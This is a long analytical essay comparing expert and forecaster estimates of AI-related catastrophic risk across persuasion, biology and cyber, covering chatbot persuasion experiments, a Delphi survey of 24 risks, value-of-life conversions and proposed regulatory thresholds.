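The counts are limited too, because they measure AI's share of detected misinformation, and a single well-timed clip could matter more than a thousand others. Fact-checkers mostly see public posts, so a private conversation between a voter and a chatbot would not appear in the table. Simon and Altay argue that mass persuasion would have left traces such as discrepancies in the polls, but a voter persuaded by a chatbot in September would report the new preference to pollsters in October, and the polls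 would match the result. Their conclusion that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects in 2024, but not subtler ones, is better supported.

Their best argument comes from older research on campaigns. A meta-analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidates Americans voted for in general elections. In another study, 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with very little effect. A panel that wants a baseline risk for AI persuasion could reasonably start with these results.

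Forecasters usually underestimate AI's abilities, as they did on mathematics and hacking tests. The 2024 elections look more like the laboratory trial with novices, where the models were very capable but people overestimated the effects of those capabilities.

### What the large experiments measured

Two sets of experiments published in December 2025 suggest the opposite. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), people exchanged a few messages with a chatbot that argued for a candidate. 404 Media reported the main results. Among 2,306 Americans in 2024, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of video ads in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. A chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Among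 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, shifts reached about 10 points.

The second set, in *Science*, tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models with 76,977 people in the UK, across 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion increased the persuasive effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. These increases are relative, so a 51% gain would turn a 10-point shift into about 15 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, an author of both papers, told 404 Media that a model pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

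Model size mattered less, with each tenfold increase in computing power adding about 1.6 points, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. If that trend held, a thousandfold increase would add about 5 points. This is some evidence against the idea that larger models alone will soon be able to persuade anyone of anything.

#### From a conversation to an election

A panel could use these results as an anchor, but they supply only one factor in a longer calculation. Suppose a campaign gets a share r of all voters to talk to its chatbot, a share s of those switch to its candidate, and a share k of the switches last until election day. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by

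2 × r × s × k

Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect remained after more than a month, so k might be one-third. The table uses 4% and 10% for s, based on the sizes of the measured shifts, although a 4-point move on a preference scale does not mean that 4% of people change their vote.

| Voters who talk to the chatbot | Change in margin if 4% switch | Change in margin if 10% switch |
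|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 points | 0.07 points |
| 10% | 0.27 points | 0.67 points |
| 50% | 1.3 points | 3.3 points |

The result depends mostly on how many voters the AI reaches, which the experiments do not measure. Their participants had been recruited and knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real politics. A campaign has to find voters willing to talk to its chatbot, and its opponents can build one too. Rand suggests that the effects were smaller in the US because voters there had already heard many of the arguments. If so, the effects might shrink elsewhere once every party uses the same method.

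On the other hand, Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that slanted its chatbot would reach more people than any campaign could pay to reach. Simon and Altay think people would notice all but the subtlest attempts, and that a backlash would follow. But the table suggests a subtle attempt could change the result of a close race if it reached half the electorate.

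None of this gives a panel the probability of a catastrophe. The panel would still have to judge how likely the wrong winner is to do something disastrous, and persuasion experiments provide no evidence about that.

The experiments also measure averages, while some of the worst outcomes could depend on a few unusual people. If one chatbot user in a million would be talked into serious violence, there would be about 300 such people among 300 million users, but the chance of finding at least one among 77,000 participants would be about 7%. No responsible researcher would test whether a chatbot could talk participants into violence.

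## One panel judging every domain

When separate panels estimate biological and cyber risk, a gap between their figures may reflect who was on each panel as much as the dangers themselves. An organiser can try to avoid this by asking one panel about every kind of harm, with one definition of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) did this for 24 kinds of AI risk. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland led the project, a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. It ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and the results came out in June 2026.

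### How the 272 experts answered

The organisers recruited people by email, through other participants and professional networks, and with a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited through channels they could track, 163 completed the survey. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI risk, but did not need a forecasting record.

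For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) for the five years to late 2030, so 20 points on "catastrophic" meant a 20% chance of catastrophic harm. The experts did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds new precautions specific to AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which companies and governments make cost-effective efforts.

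The table shows the panel's mean probabilities of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Self-declared experts | Business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
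| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 7% |

(The 7% for false information comes from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* (2026), a trade-press article that gets another of the study's rankings wrong.)

The category closest to political persuasion is "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale". Saeri and colleagues plot its probability on a chart but do not state it in the text, though they say that all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more even with mitigations. The 22.1% they report for disinformation is the share of experts who named it among their top three concerns, not its probability.

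We cannot distinguish dangerous capabilities from weapons based on the intervals. The 8.2-point gap between weapons and false information is about twice its standard error if we treat the two groups of experts as separate, so it is probably not due to chance in sampling. It could still result from how the organisers defined the categories and the harm.

The business-as-usual forecasts also depend on a condition that may well not hold. In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If any of them does, nobody will be able to score those forecasts. Nobody could score the forecasts for the alternative scenario either, because its description is too vague. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short on purpose, and acknowledge that experts may have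 imagined different policies.

### What counted as a catastrophe

The organisers defined each level of harm in ten areas, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. A risk was catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". If several kinds of harm were possible, the experts were to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study.

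This definition equates one death with $100,000, so a cyberattack that costs $100 billion and kills nobody gets the same rating as an epidemic that kills a million people. The severe level begins above 99 deaths or at $100 million, which is about $1 million a death. This tenfold difference between levels distorts comparisons between cyber and biology, because cyberattacks mostly cost money and biological attacks mostly kill.

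The scale also has no level for financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The organisers first set the threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the top of the severe level at $10 billion.

This approach works worst for persuasion. The democratic norms column lists "election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns" as minor harm, the same level as a loss of $10,000 to $1 million. The toxic content column lists nationwide disinformation as an example of severe harm. Experts were instructed to use the highest level, which would make a national disinformation campaign severe. But one expert commented that they had used the democratic norms column for disinformation, which puts the same campaign two levels lower.

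An authoritarian takeover is also rated only "severe" unless it is global or permanent. Saeri and colleagues concede that the harms at each level may not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

#### One event or five years of losses

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a catastrophic outcome in the study as an event. However, experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause each level of harm over five years, and the question did not specify a single event. At least one expert divided $100 billion by five to get a threshold of $20 billion a year, and wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already exceed it. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost a year's work, the harm would reach $100 billion, even if society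 as a whole were flourishing.

Anyone who thinks the world has already passed the threshold should put all 100 points on "catastrophic", and a few such answers can raise the mean substantially. If all 84 self-declared experts on weapons and cyberattacks answered, the interval around their mean implies a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points, which is larger than the mean of 21%. Ten answers of 100% and 74 of about 10% would produce that mean and spread. Other patterns are possible, but a spread that wide around a low mean usually comes from a minority of very high answers. The typical expert therefore probably gave much less than 21%.

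The lowest estimates also look odd. The panel gave every risk at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, including exposure to toxic content and AI systems that work less well for some groups of people. The format may be partly responsible, because people with five boxes to fill tend to put a few points in each. If this tendency added five points to every business-as-usual estimate, then without those points a weapons or cyber catastrophe would be rated about twice as likely as one from false information, instead of 1.6 times as likely.

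### Where biology, cyber and persuasion went

The 24 categories do not separate the three domains. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so experts could give the same answer while fearing different threats, such as engineered viruses or drones. The 21.0% therefore can't be divided into a biological part and a cyber part.

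Persuasion has the opposite problem. The definitions in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* spread it over at least four categories:

- disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, which covers deliberate campaigns
- loss of consensus reality, which covers personalised misinformation that leaves people without shared facts
- fraud, scams and targeted manipulation
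- dangerous capabilities, which include persuasion along with cyber-offence and weapons development

False information, the only one of the top five that sounds like a persuasion risk, is defined to cover falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently, such as a chatbot getting a drug dose wrong. A propaganda campaign fits that definition less well. The 12.8% is therefore not an estimate of persuasion risk, and comparing it with the 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks doesn't show that persuasion is the smaller danger.

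Because the categories overlap, their probabilities can't be added up either, as the researchers warned in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If the 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

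1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If instead the answers all refer to the same few disasters, the total could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the most likely category. The organisers did not ask for an overall probability, so the category figures can't be checked against one.

#### Different raters for each risk

Each expert on the panel rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. A comparison between two risks is therefore still partly a comparison between two groups of experts.

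Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. There is no reason to expect every group to exaggerate by the same factor. The 34 people who rated environmental harm gave it a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe even with mitigations, the same figure as for weapons and cyberattacks. They may know something the others don't, or a small group that chose to specialise in the subject may take an especially dark view of it. The organisers did not score the experts on seed questions, which might have shown whether one group's 12% meant the same as another's.

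Because the data are public, a researcher could easily remove the difference between groups by comparing the two answers from each expert who rated both weapons and disinformation. Many of the experts rated several risks. If expertise in these two areas were unrelated, about 30 of the 272 would have claimed both, and the true number is probably higher because people's interests cluster. The comparison would not fix the problems with the categories or the scale.

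### Two rankings that disagree

Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by an average severity score, which MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains. The severity levels are numbered 1 to 5, and the score is the sum of each level's number multiplied by its probability. The top five scores range from 3.44 to 3.49. An expert who moved five of their 100 points from severe to catastrophic would change their own score by 0.05, the whole gap between first and fifth, so the order of the five means very little.

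The score also makes every step between levels equally large. A risk that is certain to cause severe harm scores 4, while one with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm scores

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3

Yet the expected loss from the first is at most $10 billion, and from the second it is at least $50 billion. Anyone mainly concerned with catastrophes should use the probability of catastrophe instead of the severity score. The choice affects the ranking. For example, environmental harm has a higher probability of catastrophe under business as usual (17%, according to PPC Land) than false information, but its severity score is too low for the top five.

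In a separate question, all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. This was the only question on which the same people judged every domain.

| Risk | Share who named it a top concern |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

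Competitive dynamics and false information are in the top five for severity but not in the top five concerns, where two kinds of persuasion replace them. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns and 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may be more vivid to people outside the field, or that experts care about harms the severity scale doesn't capture well. Given how the scale treats elections, the second explanation is plausible for persuasion.

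The organisers' choice of categories affects this ranking too, and may have decided whether persuasion or weapons came first. If no expert named both disinformation and loss of consensus reality, a category combining the two would have reached 43.7% and come first by a wide margin. If everyone who named loss of consensus reality also named disinformation, the combined category would have stayed at 22.1%. Splitting weapons from cyberattacks would probably have moved both down the list.

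### The same people for every question

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which also supplied the forecasts of cybercrime losses and democratic backsliding, asks the same people all the questions, which avoids the problem of different raters. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel's AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters usually gave lower risks than experts in the 2022 tournament, but they gave a higher one here, perhaps because this event is much smaller and closer to ordinary accidents.

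Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. A biological attack would fall into that last group. The institute does not list persuasion as a cause.

That order does not show which domain is most dangerous, because the threshold is low for deaths and high for financial damage. The table shows the financial damage equivalent to one death under each threshold.

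| Threshold | Deaths | Financial damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, catastrophic | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| California and New York laws | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Expert panel's harm event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

An infrastructure failure that kills 60 people and an epidemic that kills ten million both count as harm events. Small disasters are more frequent than large ones, so forecasters will mostly name whatever causes the small ones. A ransomware wave that costs $90 billion and kills nobody doesn't count. An organiser could therefore move cyber up or down relative to biology by changing the threshold, without anyone on the panel changing their mind.

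#### Checking one panel against the other

Any single event that kills a million people or costs $100 billion would also meet the expert panel's lower threshold. A harm event should therefore be more likely than a catastrophe from any one of the Delphi study's categories, unless the Delphi experts were mainly thinking of intangible harms.

It doesn't seem to be. Assuming that a harm event happens, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035, and a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the second figure by the overall probabilities gives about a 16% chance by 2031 for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The Delphi experts gave 21.0% to a weapons or cyber catastrophe alone, by late 2030. (If the one-in-four figure is not conditional on the event happening, the harm event comes out at 25%, which is only slightly higher.)

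Part of the gap comes from comparing a median with a mean, which a few high answers may have inflated. Some Delphi experts also added up losses over five years, and the 21.0% assumes no new precautions. With mitigations the figure falls to 12%, but even that leaves little probability for the smaller accidents that would also count as harm events. The Delphi figures therefore look too high to use as the probability of a single disaster, even if they accurately reflect how worried the specialists are.

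#### Deaths of a tenth of humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert's probabilities for the slow and rapid scenarios used in the cybercrime forecasts.

| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
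| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the estimated risk is five times as high for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. The biology experts also gave a fivefold increase, but for an AI that matched a team of virologists on a written test. AI that matches or surpasses the best people is a much bigger change, so at least one of these increases is probably wrong.

With rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of it to AI, which leaves roughly 5% for other causes. With slow progress, the median expert attributed 30% of the total to AI. If that 30% corresponds to the 2% risk from AI, the total is nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. Medians don't have to fit together this neatly, so the match is some evidence that the panel was consistent. It also suggests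 that these experts did not expect rapid AI progress to make other catastrophes much more or less likely.

The forecasters disagreed, however, about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it, while others saw substantial risks that didn't involve AI. If a terrorist used a chatbot's advice to start a pandemic, the first group would presumably count it as an AI catastrophe, but some of the second group might not. Biology's share of the total would depend on whether such cases counted, and the published forecasts do not split the risk by domain anyway.

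### Which design compares domains better

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has the better design for comparing domains. The same people answer every question, some of them have forecasting records, and most of the outcomes are countable deaths or dollars. But the panel has not yet used this design to compare persuasion, cyber and biology. Its questions on cybercrime, democracy and deaths each use different units, and it ranks the causes of a harm event without giving their probabilities.

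The Delphi study covers far more risks, and its figures usefully show which ones specialists in each field take seriously. Its common scale is misleading, though, because different people used it for different risks and the harms at each level are not equivalent. Despite the shared scale, its figures may be less comparable than those from separate biological and cyber panels, which at least described specific events.

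An organiser could combine the strengths of both by asking one fixed group how likely it is that an AI-assisted biological attack will kill more than a million people in a single event by 2030, and then asking the same about an AI-assisted cyberattack. The group could then answer both questions again for $100 billion in damage. Keeping deaths and money separate would let readers apply their own exchange rate, so the organiser would not have to set one.

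Persuasion would still need an agreed measure of damage to democracy. Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study to settle which harms belong at the same level. Its participants would have to decide, for example, how many deaths are as bad as the permanent loss of free elections in one large country. People disagree about that because their values differ, so better forecasting won't resolve it.

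## Putting separate biological, cyber and persuasion estimates side by side

Using only published figures and correct arithmetic, a researcher can conclude either that AI adds a hundred times as much biological risk as cyber risk, or that it adds less biological risk than cyber risk. The answers differ because experts in the original studies estimated different things, and the researcher has to choose how to make those estimates comparable.

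### What has to match

Two estimates are comparable if they use the same event, harm threshold, period, counterfactual (the world without the AI advance), assumed safeguards, panel and pooling rule. If they measure how much AI adds to a risk, they should also assume a similar advance in AI. The table applies these conditions to the two GovAI studies, which are the easiest pair to compare because Righetti worked on both.

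| Condition | Bioterrorism model | Worm study | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Epidemic started by one to five people | Data-damaging worm from any attacker, including states | No |
| Harm | Deaths, in epidemics that kill over 10,000 | Economic losses | No |
| Period | One year | One year (2026) | Yes, on paper |
| AI advance | 10 percentage points more science graduates can make a virus, and AI helps them plan | A quarter of moderately skilled hackers can write elite exploits | Unclear |
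| Counterfactual | Graduates with AI from about 2023 | No AI progress after the 2025 survey | No |
| Safeguards | No new ones | None, and anyone can download the model | Roughly |
| Panel | One author, checked by 11 reviewers | Two authors, plus experts and superforecasters | No |
| Pooling | Median of simulations | Median of simulations, or median of respondents' own totals | Partly |

The periods are also hard to compare, because the extra risk may last longer in one domain than in the other. Halstead and Righetti expect AI that writes exploits to raise the risk of worms mainly in the two weeks to three months before users install patches. After six to twelve months, defenders may benefit more, because they can use the same AI to remove flaws from software before releasing it. The bioterrorism model includes no such decline. If the extra worm risk vanished after a year while the extra biological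 risk stayed constant, a biological risk five times as large in the first year would be 25 times as large over five years.

### The dollar comparison

In Righetti's scenario, AI adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. At $8.75 million a death, a value based on US government guidance, that comes to $105 billion, which Righetti rounds to $100 billion. In the worm model, AI adds $1 billion to $10 billion in harm a year, so the biological harm looks roughly 10 to 100 times larger.

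But when the worm survey's respondents estimated total damage directly, the AI advance raised the experts' median by $52 billion and the superforecasters' by $23 billion. The biological increase is only about two to four and a half times these amounts.

There is good reason to distrust the smaller gap, because it depends on the respondents' starting totals. Halstead and Righetti consider those totals implausible, since past worms have cost around $1 billion a year on average. Applying the respondents' multiples, about 3.3 and 4.5, to that historical figure gives an increase of $2.3 billion to $3.5 billion, which again makes biology 30 to 46 times worse.

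The pooling rules also differ, because each respondent's total is a mean over possible outcomes, including very bad ones, while Righetti's 12,000 deaths is the difference between two medians. If Righetti's results are log-normal, the means are about four times the medians, and the biological increase becomes roughly $420 billion, which is 8 to 18 times the increase in the respondents' totals.

#### Changing the value of a life

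Righetti acknowledges that the choice of $8.75 million is a moral one and that lower values are defensible for deaths around the world. The report's appendix labels $3 million as the preferred value, probably a remnant of an earlier draft. The table below shows the effect of using other values. The highest and lowest are the exchange rates implied by the California and New York laws and by the large Delphi study's definition of catastrophe, not values from Righetti.

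| Value per death | Extra biological harm a year | Multiple of worm model's increase | Multiple of respondents' increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million (state laws) | $240 billion | 24 to 240 | 4.6 to 10 |
| $8.75 million (US guidance) | $105 billion | 11 to 105 | 2.0 to 4.6 |
| $3 million ($100,000 per year of life lost) | $36 billion | 3.6 to 36 | 0.7 to 1.6 |
| $1.3 million (scaled by income) | $16 billion | 1.6 to 16 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
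| $100,000 (Delphi study) | $1.2 billion | 0.1 to 1.2 | 0.02 to 0.05 |

The two risks are equal if a death is valued at $1.9 million, using the superforecasters' totals, or at $4.3 million, using the experts'. Both values are well within the range economists use. With the worm model's figures, the biological risk remains larger at any value above about $830,000 a death.

A researcher can avoid valuing lives by counting only economic damage for both biology and cyber. Righetti estimates that a pandemic does about $570,000 of economic damage per death, so 12,000 deaths would mean about $7 billion a year. That is within the worm model's range and far below the respondents' totals. Nearly all of biology's lead therefore comes from the value placed on deaths. The worm figures leave deaths out, although NotPetya encrypted virtually every Windows computer in one group of Ukrainian hospitals.

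The choice of panel affects the comparison about as much as the value assigned to a life. The median estimates from all of Righetti's reviewers imply 6,000 extra deaths, or $52.5 billion at $8.75 million each, which is almost exactly the increase in the cyber experts' totals. The six biology experts' medians imply only 2,000 extra deaths, or $17.5 billion, so if only experts are compared, the increase for worms is about three times the increase for biology. That result is fragile because the biology experts' estimated risk of an epidemic tripled but their expected deaths did not. If both had tripled, the increase would have been $87.5 billion.

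#### The empty row for persuasion

None of these comparisons include persuasion, because nobody has published the figures needed. The evidence can therefore be used to rank only biology and cyber, and the lack of figures for persuasion does not mean its risk is zero.

The nearest substitute for a persuasion estimate is the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on cybercrime losses, most of which come from fraud. Its median expert expected losses in 2031 to be $24 billion higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. That difference is close to the increase in the superforecasters' worm totals, but it doesn't count the harm from a stolen election.

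### Five years of biological risk against the Delphi panel

A comparison of probabilities avoids the value of a life, but it has problems of its own. In the 2025 biology survey, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. If the risk were the same every year, the chance over five years would be

1 − 0.997⁵ ≈ 1.5%

Saeri and colleagues' panel gave a 21.0% chance that weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. This is 14 times the survey's 1.5% for an epidemic, even though the panel's threshold for deaths was a million. Righetti's range for deaths in a successful attack, from 100,000 to 10 million, is centred on about a million, so perhaps half of the survey's epidemics would meet that threshold. Counting only those would halve the 1.5% and make the panel's estimate 28 times as high.

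Differences in definition can explain much of the gap. The 0.3% baseline assumed none of the AI advances in the survey, whereas the Delphi experts assumed AI would keep improving. The biology experts put the risk at 1.5% a year, or 7.3% over five years, if AI matched a top team of virologists. Halving that to account for the higher death threshold leaves a roughly sixfold gap.

The Delphi category also covers cyberattacks, which qualify if they cause $100 billion in losses. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI linked about 4% of the losses reported to it in 2025 to AI. If that share held worldwide, AI-related cybercrime would cost about $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. Much of this is fraud, which the Delphi study puts in another category. Still, an expert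 who added up five years of losses, as at least one did, could reach the threshold.

The choice of panel could explain the remaining factor of six just as well. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave an AI catastrophe nearly six times the probability that superforecasters gave on the same question, and biorisk experts gave an engineered-pathogen catastrophe nearly four times the superforecasters' probability. Also, the Delphi figure is a mean of self-declared experts' estimates, not a median.

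Published figures cannot show how much of the difference between estimates comes from the definitions used and how much from who was on each panel. To find out, organisers could give half of each panel the narrow question about epidemics and the other half the broad one about weapons and cyberattacks. They could then measure the effect of the definitions by comparing the halves of each panel, and the effect of panel membership by comparing answers to the same question across panels.

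### Whether relative increases avoid the problem

Relative increases have no units, and if a panel's estimates are all too high or too low by the same factor, the error cancels out. The biology experts expected risk to rise fivefold if AI matched the virologists. In the worm survey, experts expected the chance of a $10 billion worm to rise 3.5-fold, and superforecasters expected it to rise threefold.

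However, these multiples depend heavily on the AI ability the organisers chose. The next table uses Righetti's central estimates and changes only the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus, which starts at 1%.

| Gain in graduates' success rate | Annual risk of an epidemic | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 1 |
| 5 percentage points | 0.32% | 2.0 |
| 10 percentage points | 0.47% | 2.9 |
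| 25 percentage points | 0.94% | 5.8 |

The rise for biology can therefore be smaller than, equal to or larger than the roughly threefold rise for worms, depending on which row the organisers pick. Equal percentages do not make a 25-point gain among graduates equivalent to a scenario in which a quarter of hackers gain a skill, because one of these advances could be far harder for AI to achieve or could arrive years later.

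The multiple also depends on which other risks the baseline includes. Righetti's full scenario adds 0.9 percentage points to a 0.15% risk from lone attackers, a sevenfold rise. The biology survey's 0.3% baseline also includes accidents and attacks by states. Adding the same 0.9 points from AI to that baseline gives a fourfold rise.

Relative increases can help identify which field a given AI advance would change most, but they are a poor guide to where the most harm would occur. A fivefold rise from 0.3% adds 1.2 percentage points, while a threefold rise from 5% adds 10.

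### False precision

In the calculations above, defensible assumptions changed a figure such as $100 billion, or the figure beside it, by factors of ten or more. Righetti's own range for the extra harm runs from $10 billion to $1 trillion. A reader is likely to remember the single figure, because it looks like a measurement, and forget the range.

Breaking a risk into factors does not necessarily help. One of Righetti's reviewers worried that errors would compound and said, "I lose track of what I think as I work through". Righetti also notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached vastly different conclusions. Specialists have long debated whether quantified risk assessment suits terrorism, and many recommend combining it with qualitative analysis.

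Caveats are also easy to miss. Saeri and colleagues report in their abstract how many of the 24 risks are above 10%, but they explain in a footnote that their percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the harm scale could move individual risks across the 10% threshold.

Halstead and Righetti accept that numbers can mislead in this way, but argue that explicit, order-of-magnitude estimates are better than intuition alone. A company that releases a model without safeguards has already judged the risk acceptable, whether or not it wrote down a probability. If it did, a critic can find and challenge the assumption that matters. Bunn and Mueller's readers, for example, can at least see where the two models differ.

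This is a strong argument for publishing the estimates but a weaker one for using them to rank dangers. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and removes a tenth of the extra biological risk. Even at the bottom of Righetti's range, it would prevent $1 billion of harm a year, so it is worth buying whichever estimate in the range is right. But if a government can fund only one programme, either biology or cyber, the choice could depend on whether it values a life at $3 million or $8.75 million, and on which of the cyber figures it trusts.

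### Aligning thresholds across domains

Companies and regulators could agree on thresholds in advance instead of comparing finished estimates. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds, called floors, and would let any company set stricter ones. A model would reach the lowest cyber floor if it completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network within a fixed computing budget.

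In April 2026 two models met that condition. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos in six of ten. OpenAI's rules classed GPT-5.5 as "High", which led to extra safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, although the company initially limited access to Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations. A common floor would have triggered safeguards for both models. Newer models have since succeeded on a harder AISI exercise, so this lowest floor no longer separates the leading models.

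Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to prevent one lucky run from triggering the floor. The rule doesn't prevent this, because the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval they specify rises above zero after a single success, however many attempts fail.

Once the evidence exists, the proposed floor for biology would draw on a panel's estimates of how much AI raises the chance of success at each stage of an attack. A simulation would combine these estimates. The floor would apply if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a set multiple, such as a doubling, and if the gains came from the practical stages of an attack, where the main obstacles now lie, and not just from planning.

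A regulator using both floors would be cautious about poorly understood biological risks but lenient about poorly tested cyber ones. Suppose two biology panels both have a median increase of 1.3 times. The 90th percentile might be 1.6 for a fairly confident panel, which is below the floor, and 3 for a very unsure one, which is above it. In cyber, less testing makes a model less likely to reach the floor. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, but only a 41% chance in five.

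The harms aren't directly comparable either. Anterola and colleagues calculate, from values they chose for illustration, that public access to a model like Mythos would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm. They compare this with the $1 billion threshold in California's law, but that threshold applies to a single incident, and about 73% of their total comes from phishing and other low-skill crime. The annual total could be 68 times the threshold without any one incident reaching it. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

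Biological harm is left in deaths to avoid a contestable conversion into dollars. But if regulators apply the law's death limit to biology and its dollar limit to cyber, they are still making that conversion, at $20 million a death. They could avoid it by setting one limit for both on the increase in the annual probability of an event with a given death toll. If the limit were 0.1 percentage points for events that kill more than 10,000 people, the increase in Righetti's scenario would be nine times the limit. Nobody could yet apply that limit to computer worms, because the worm study does not estimate deaths.

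Anterola and colleagues' proposal does not cover persuasion, but their approach to automated AI research could be a model for it. They could not estimate the harm from AI that speeds up its own development, so they proposed a limit on the speed itself, at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. Regulators could similarly limit how far a model may shift opinions in a standard experiment. Every company would then face the same rule on persuasion, but regulators would not know whether it was stricter or looser than the rule for biology.
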